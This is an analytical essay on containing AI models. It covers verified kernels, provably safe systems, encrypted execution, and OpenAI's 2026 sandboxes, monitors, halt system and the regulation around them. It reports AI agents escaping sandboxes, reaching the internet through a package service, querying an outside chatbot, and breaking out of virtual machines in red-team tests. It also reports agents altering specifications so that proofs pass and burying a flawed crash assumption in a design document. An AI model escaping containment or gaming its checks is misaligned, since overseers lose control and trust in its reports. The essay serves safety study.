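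Testing can't establish non-interference, because the definition compares every possible pair of runs. A proof can instead show that if two states of the machine look the same to the observer, they will still look the same after any single operation. Two runs that start out looking the same will then stay that way, however long they last.

An AI that satisfied this definition completely could not give anyone an answer. Designers therefore use a version called intransitive non-interference, which permits some channels. For example, the AI might be allowed to send messages to a checking program, which could pass them on, but have no direct route to the outside. The theorem then rules out every other route in the model, but it doesn't limit what the AI can achieve through the permitted ones.

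### What the seL4 proofs cover

The best-known proofs of this kind concern seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 10,000 lines of verified code. It is small because it leaves most jobs, such as storing files, to ordinary programs, which it keeps apart. According to seL4's developers, the proofs establish several things:

- The kernel's source code does exactly what its formal specification describes.
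- The machine code matches the source code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.
- A program can't change another program's data, interfere with its resources or learn its information without authorisation.
- A setup tool configures the system to match a written description of which programs may access what.

Not every processor and configuration has all of these proofs. The developers report no functional correctness defects in the verified code since they completed the first proof in 2009. But they have found defects in unverified configurations, including those for multicore processors and for hardware virtualisation on Intel-type chips. Data centres depend on both features. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes the multicore proof as work in progress.

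seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what could still go wrong. The hardware has to behave as the formal model predicts. About 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code have to be correct. Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor must be absent or well behaved. In slides on the confidentiality theorem, NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre that developed seL4, listed stricter conditions. This kind of memory access had to be off, and so did interrupts from devices. A guest with its own GPU would break the first condition.

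The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing. *Time Protection* (2018) linked this gap to Lampson's confinement problem and argued that operating systems should separate programs in time as well as in memory. This requires dividing or clearing the shared parts of the processor and making each switch between programs take a fixed time, because a variable delay would itself carry information.

The seL4 kernel can't close every timing channel without help from the hardware. Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the x86 and Arm processors tested by earlier researchers had no way to reset some of their shared parts, so some channels stayed open. An experimental processor now has the missing features, but Sison's group is still working on the proof. The group is also trying to prove that the formal specification matches what programmers would expect from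 the seL4 manual. Until they succeed, a program could rely on behaviour that the manual describes but nobody has proved.

### The case for provably safe systems

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose extending this approach to AI itself and to any dangerous equipment it might use. Their proposal relies on proofs being easy to check, even when they are very hard to find. One program that checks proofs across mainstream mathematics is 300 lines long. However intelligent an AI becomes, it can't prove something false or do something that is provably impossible. People could therefore accept code and proofs from an AI they don't trust, as long as the AI doesn't write the checker.

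Tegmark and Omohundro propose that each program carry a proof that it meets its specification, and that hardware run only programs with such a proof. A GPU would run only certified AI systems, and a machine that makes DNA would need a proof that each order was safe. They argue that weaker safeguards would not be enough. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events must violate it, and a powerful AI might find that sequence.

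For a precise model of a computer, checking every state could in principle show whether containment is secure. In practice, the shortest proof might be too long for anyone to find, and a violation might be just as hard to find. A system with no known proof of safety may therefore have no flaw that anyone could use.

The specification is a bigger difficulty. Nobody knows how to write "do not harm people" as a formula, and Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with requirements that are easier to state, such as that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. A system that met this requirement perfectly would still let in an agent that had found valid credentials, as OpenAI's agents did for Hugging Face.

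Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that provably safe AI will generally not be built from neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Researchers would have to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Nobody has done this for an entire large language model. They concede that an AI might need human-level intelligence to turn all its own knowledge into code, by which time it could be too late. They hope that a second AI could extract the knowledge by studying the first from outside. Proving that a container works doesn't require rewriting the AI as code, so it is a much more realistic goal for now.

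### Cheaper proofs, same specifications

The main practical objection to proofs used to be the labour they required. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate that the work on seL4 took about 20 person-years. In an earlier test, GPT-4 had proved only 20 per cent of a set of relatively easy seL4 theorems. He, Li and colleagues trained a small language model to suggest one proof step at a time and used conventional software to check each step and discard dead ends. Their system proved up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a broader seL4 test, and it reduced experts' proof-writing by about 80 per cent when used alongside them.

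In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude agents to verify an entire kernel, a 6,657-line teaching system called xv6. The work took 102 days, which is under seven person-months even if both men worked every day. It cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus computer rental. The agents wrote most of the proof's 1.6 million lines, and a small, trusted program checked the proof. When the kernel's code changed, the agents typically repaired the proof in 35 minutes.

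The xv6 proof covers details that the seL4 proofs assume, such as start-up code and the handling of memory tables. It also covers a simple sandbox, in which a program can print anything on the screen but can't corrupt the kernel or change files it has no permission to use. But Kaashoek and Zeldovich have not proved non-interference, so their theorem doesn't rule out leaks from one program to another.

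Their account also shows why people still have to read the theorems closely. One theorem was supposed to show that files survive a crash, but it assumed the computer started with a fresh disk after every crash. An agent had recorded this problem in a long design document, but the two researchers learned of it only when they asked whether any work remained. Early in the project, agents had also changed specifications to make the proofs easier.

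Others have had similar experiences. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software in which agents mixed up the order of values in a key calculation, and the code still passed every proof: "The proof was correct, but the relevant property had never been specified." According to *Vero* (2026), GPT-5.5 can satisfy 87.3 per cent of individual specifications without necessarily completing whole programs. If a program had 20 specifications and the model's chances on them were independent, it would satisfy all of them only

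0.873^20 ≈ 7 per cent

of the time. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person with a team of agents verified a system from its software down to its chip design in five weeks. It still concludes that AI has made candidate proofs cheaper without, by itself, making them cheaper to trust.

Checking tools can fail too. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports errors in three proof checkers and five solvers, the programs that verification tools use to answer logical questions. Philipp's system therefore accepts a solver's answer only if a verified checker approves it, and it stops agents from editing specifications that people have reviewed. When he attacked his own system, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforce the rules failed in six places. He fixed those failures, but an agent could still deliberately disable the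 tools because they run under the agent's user account. A team that wants an untrusted AI to prove a container secure therefore already needs a fairly good container to run that AI in.

### Running an AI under encryption

In 2010, Paul Christiano proposed a container that relies on cryptography. Ordinary encryption protects data only until somebody uses it, because a computer has to decrypt the data first. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data that it can't read.

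Homomorphic encryption allows someone to compute on data without seeing it. In a toy version, the owner of the number 7 hides it by adding a secret key, 1,000, and gives the result to a stranger. The stranger triples 1,007 and returns 3,021. The owner subtracts three times the key and gets 21, which is 3 × 7, although the stranger never saw the 7. This toy version would be easy to break, and it can't multiply two hidden numbers. Craig Gentry published the first scheme for arbitrary computations on encrypted data in 2009.

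Christiano wanted to use such a scheme to obtain a safe AI from an unsafe one:

1. The operators encrypt the unsafe AI and its data, and keep the key elsewhere.
2. The AI runs in encrypted form and tries to write a second AI that a program can verify as safe.
3. The operators destroy the first AI.
4. The verifying program examines the second AI, also in encrypted form, and the operators decrypt only its one-bit verdict.
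5. If the verdict is positive, they run the second AI in encrypted form and decrypt its output.

The computer handles only numbers that look random to anyone without the key. Its heat, radio emissions and use of memory should therefore reveal nothing about what the AI is computing. This deals with many covert channels at once, including ones nobody has thought of. The guarantee holds as long as nobody can break the encryption or steal the key. It covers only leaks from the AI, which can still learn from any data the operators encrypt for it.

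*FHE can't save us*, a reply to Christiano's proposal, estimates that encrypted computation takes 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much work as ordinary computation. An AI that normally answers a question in one minute would need about 17 hours at the lower figure and almost two years at the higher one. The essay suggests that the factor might fall to between 10 and 100 under very optimistic assumptions about new hardware and algorithms. Whoever held the key would also have sole control over a very powerful system. Several parties could share the key, but running the computation jointly would multiply the work by roughly another 100.

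Encryption also protects people only until they decrypt an answer. An answer that is persuasive or contains a harmful design is then as dangerous as it would have been without encryption. An agent that uses tools would be especially hard to run this way, because somebody would have to decrypt each command before it could take effect.

Christiano accepted that verifying a safe AI is probably extremely difficult. He suggested using the scheme for problems whose answers a program can check, and decrypting only the answers that pass. If a problem has exactly one right answer, the AI can choose only whether to give it, but if there are 1,024, its choice among them can carry 10 bits of information. The operators still have to decide how much information to let out through the answers, even though the encryption closes the unintended channels.

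### From the model to the machine

A proof about a container applies to a mathematical model, and the model may be wrong. While working on xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the standard formal model of RISC-V processors. In the model, one processor core could restore a memory mapping that another had just deleted. They noticed the error because it kept them from completing a proof. If the model had been safer than the real chip, the proof would have succeeded and they might never have noticed. They compare their model with real chips and an emulator, but tests can't cover every case.

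The seL4 developers say that even a mathematical proof gives no absolute guarantee about the physical world. A faulty chip or a cosmic ray can change memory in ways that the proof's hardware model doesn't allow. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that a proof of safety would still hold after the next revision of physics. An ordinary error in the hardware model seems a more immediate danger. The theorem about the boxed agent BoMAI has a similar limit, since it assumes that nobody tampers with the computer.

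Operators also decide which channels to permit. A verified kernel could have guaranteed that OpenAI's agents communicated only through approved services, but the agents reached the internet through one of those, a package service. seL4's setup tool can prevent some configuration errors by making the system match a written description. It would help less in a case like Anthropic's, in which a misunderstanding with Irregular left models connected to the internet, because the tool would have reproduced any mistake that the misunderstanding introduced into the description.

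## What does strong containment cost, and who pays for it?

A proof can show that a container has only the openings its operators chose, but operators leave those openings because their agents need them. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI closed many connections it had previously allowed. Its accounts of that work are probably the best public evidence of the burden strong containment puts on a developer.

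### OpenAI's new sandboxes

OpenAI first stopped its most capable models in every research job that could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a narrower way of running code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new rules, which require a stronger sandbox for any job that runs code written by a model and for software that a model's output could compromise.

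虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), a Chinese report on the training environment, explains how the sandboxes work on Linux. The agent's code runs in a software container that limits the files and programs it can reach. The container runs inside a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel, so an agent that escapes the container still has to get past the hypervisor. Firewalls and cloud settings separate the whole cluster from the internet.

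OpenAI also removed shared services that agents might attack and reduced standing access rights in its research systems. It designed the new network controls so that an agent could not reach the internet just by taking over one supporting service, as agents had done in July.

On 20 September, an agent working on a search exercise exploited a configuration error in these controls to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's current safeguards, the company then added two independent layers of blocks.

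Frontier training now runs without live internet access. Agents that need to practise searching and browsing use a stored, indexed collection of real web pages.

DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) reports that OpenAI also had teams of its strongest models attack the training environment. The agents used hundreds of billions of tokens trying to reach the internet, cross internal boundaries and pass information between sandboxes. They broke out of the lightweight virtual machines in several experiments, and found weaknesses in almost every remaining service with a limited internet connection.

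OpenAI had told these agents to look for flaws and given some of them source code, so an agent in ordinary training would probably find fewer flaws. But the company had already spent weeks strengthening this environment. It has since fixed flaws and added monitoring, and its models continue to test the boundaries.

### Noticing a breach and stopping the model

OpenAI's monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything suspicious to AI systems that need more compute, which examine the agent's commands, its available reasoning and the whole run. If these systems find a likely breach of a critical boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the job if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

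This system did not cover the July evaluations. In August, OpenAI required it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, the company was monitoring everything its frontier models produced in research.

In September, the system detected the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But the run continued until about two and a half hours after the first connection. If the alert was the most serious kind, the 30-minute rule should have ended the run after about 45 minutes.

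OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An agent has to keep requesting more text from the servers that run the model. As 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) explains, the servers check whether the agent's job still has permission to run, and reject the request if somebody has halted the job. Halting can take up to 35 seconds because the servers briefly reuse the results of earlier permission checks. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

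The servers enforce the halt, so it works even if the researcher who wrote the job forgot to include a way to stop it. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from frontier research jobs, so a fault in Control Room can stop valuable work by accident.

The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order. In September, 132 of the 150 minutes passed after a person had started looking at the alert, and a faster switch can't shorten the time people take to decide. For some breaches, OpenAI no longer waits for a person's decision and automatically stops the job, as it does when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

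### The bill

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers, although the share varies a lot from job to job. At that rate, every five processors running agents need a sixth to watch them. A company with a fixed number of processors could use only

1 / 1.2 ≈ 83 per cent

of them for the agents' own work.

Attacking its own sandboxes probably cost OpenAI much less than the September pause. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 300 billion tokens would cost $3 million. Leaving 100,000 processors idle for the eleven days of the pause would cost about $53 million at $2 an hour each. These prices are illustrative, and OpenAI may have given its processors other work.

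The September pause was the second. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It moved staff to security and safety work, and wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for either.

The delay affected safety research, which also requires running dangerous models. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment jobs to the new environment first, but many other jobs were still waiting in August.

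Unless OpenAI raises its prices, its investors bear these costs. Customers may also pay indirectly by waiting longer for new models.

A company may also fall behind if it uses strong containment and its rivals do not. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which OpenAI said that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and proposed that all leading developers follow the same rules. Each would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed an agreed level of ability. OpenAI has not settled what the first level should be or how a developer would pass the check. Its argument could be right even though it would benefit from having its rivals follow the same rules.

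When containment fails, people other than the developer bear some of the losses. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair an intrusion that began in another company's test. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore spend too little on containment, just as a factory that doesn't pay for its pollution will spend too little on filters.

### Every connection is useful to somebody

Before July, OpenAI let many of its sandboxed agents download software through the shared package service. Some jobs needed web pages or software packages, and a programming agent that can't install anything is much less useful. OpenAI wrote that its controls "balanced security and utility" based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

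Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, disagreed that this access was worth the risk, telling The Stack it was "entirely unnecessary". Operators can often guess what an agent will need and put it in the sandbox beforehand, but that takes more preparation, and they will sometimes guess wrong.

OpenAI's stored web pages are one such solution. They let agents practise searching without a live connection, but an agent can't visit a page that nobody saved, and the collection gets out of date. Stored pages also make some skills harder to practise, such as dealing with a site that changes while the agent is using it.

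Tighter restrictions can also give an agent a stronger reason to break out, as the impossible spreadsheet task did in May. A developer that removes internet access without checking that its exercises can still be completed will create more impossible tasks. OpenAI is now changing its scoring to reward agents that recognise a broken task and then ask for help or stop safely. If that works, strict containment will be safer and less frustrating to use.

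Even an offline training environment needs some connections that its agents don't need for their tasks. Staff use them to log in and run the environment, and the machines use them to send out records of their performance and activity. OpenAI's testers found weaknesses in these connections and in other services. Removing the connections would close some ways out but make it harder to see what the agents were doing.

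### Layers that fail together

OpenAI describes its approach as defence in depth, which means using several barriers so that the failure of one does not compromise the whole system. How much this helps depends on whether the barriers fail independently.

Suppose an attacker has to get past three layers, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same attempt is

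0.01³ = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Now suppose that all three layers trust the same internal service, and anyone who controls that service can get past all of them. If the service fails once in 200 attempts, the chance becomes

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.005,

which is about 5,000 times higher. A fourth layer that trusted the same service would hardly change the result.

OpenAI's package service had this effect in 2026.

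Nuclear engineers call this a common-cause failure. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and a tsunami then flooded nearly all of its backup generators. Having many generators did not help much because they were vulnerable to the same flood. Engineers therefore try to give backup systems different locations, designs and power sources.

Layers of defence are harder to keep independent against an AI than against a flood. A capable agent may keep trying until it finds a weak layer, and the skill that gets it through one virtual machine will probably help with the next. OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the agent, the monitor and the tester all come from the same family of models, they may overlook the same flaw.

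*Catching Treacherous Turn*, by Alexey Turchin, who writes about risks to human survival, also uses nuclear reactors as a model. It combines earlier containment proposals into a series of levels, like the successive barriers around a reactor core. It also limits how often anyone runs the system, because even a small chance of failure on each run adds up over many runs.

If the operators in the example above accept a total risk of 1 per cent and each run makes one attempt, three independent layers would allow about 10,000 runs, since 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01. With the shared service, they could run the system only twice. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem about the motion of fluids, which would have used up the larger allowance. Turchin's limit therefore suits a rare and dangerous experiment much better than the ordinary training of a commercial model.

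### What nuclear engineers would ask for

International guidance for existing nuclear plants sets a target of less than one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Engineers estimate a plant's rate by working out how often each pump, valve and power supply fails and how those failures combine. AI developers have no comparable figures for their sandboxes. A sandbox's weak points change with every software update, and each new model may be better at finding them.

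Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, criticised AI developers for using the terms of safety engineering without its methods. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written while she was at Trail of Bits, she argued that they confuse safety with alignment, which is whether a model does what its developers intend. A system that does exactly what its developers intend can still be unsafe. She wanted developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate before assessing what could go wrong, but those conditions are difficult to define for a model that people can use for almost anything.

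This part of her criticism is easier to answer for a model in a sandbox than for one sold to the public. Operators can list the tools, files and connections in a training environment, so they have a definite system to assess, though they still can't estimate how often it will fail.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

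A nuclear operator has to convince an outside regulator before it starts a reactor, whereas under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* an internal advisory group recommends safeguards to the company's leaders. The leaders can reject the recommendations, although a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has described its egress caps, its automated searches of transcripts and its tests in which unreleased models try to escape.

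Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that developers train a model to be safe and, as a second line of defence, treat it like an employee who might be hostile, by restricting its access and monitoring what it does. The paper is a research plan, so readers can't tell from it how much of this Google applies to the models it is training now.

The cryptographer Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, mentions containment incidents at Anthropic and Google as well as at OpenAI. Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have published what its monitoring costs, how quickly it can halt a model or how many independent layers separate its training from the internet. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI's containment is weaker than its rivals' or whether OpenAI has disclosed more.

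### How much should anyone rely on containment?

Babcock and colleagues saw containment as a temporary aid to testing, and OpenAI uses it roughly this way. The table shows how the company's safeguards change as more people use a model.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Only what its sandbox allows | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems | Alignment, filters that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring |
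| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, filters and investigation of misuse |

A model leaves its strictest sandbox before the public can use it. OpenAI calls letting its staff use a model a major change in risk and requires a safety review first. If reviewers wrongly approve a dangerous model, the virtual machines and offline training will only have delayed the harm.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* instead argues that containment should be one permanent layer among several, alongside alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring. For research, the company puts isolation first because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Experience with models outside the strictest sandboxes supports using the other layers too. After incidents with a model designed to work for long periods, OpenAI stopped staff from using the model and turned its failures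 into new tests. The company found that models that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in real use.

Critics worry that containment gives developers false confidence, and the July incident is good evidence for this. OpenAI had tested and approved the sandbox, and it probably would not have switched off other safeguards there if it had expected the sandbox to fail. Monitoring every run and testing the sandbox continuously make such overconfidence less likely, provided that developers don't relax these checks after a year without incidents.

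Keeping a model internal would not remove the risk. OpenAI never intended to release the model that carried out most of the July attack. A company would have to contain such a model for as long as the model was in use, not just during testing.

### What the law requires

In its compliance documents, OpenAI (2026) names two sets of requirements, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Neither sets a technical standard for containing models that a company uses internally.

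The California law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments and report serious safety incidents. A developer can choose its own safeguards, but the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't follow its framework. This makes a company's promises partly enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less.

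The European code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers protecting model weights, including from models that might copy themselves, and it mentions sandboxing. It does not specify how strong a sandbox must be, how quickly a developer must be able to halt a model or how often a breach would be acceptable. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so a model used only for a company's own research may fall outside it.

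Some of the strictest rules are therefore the companies' own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" threshold, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that some of the company's internal practices go beyond current legal requirements, so OpenAI could drop those practices without breaking current law.

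*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that American lawmakers were already pushing for mandatory kill switches in September. By early December, Congress had not passed a law requiring them.
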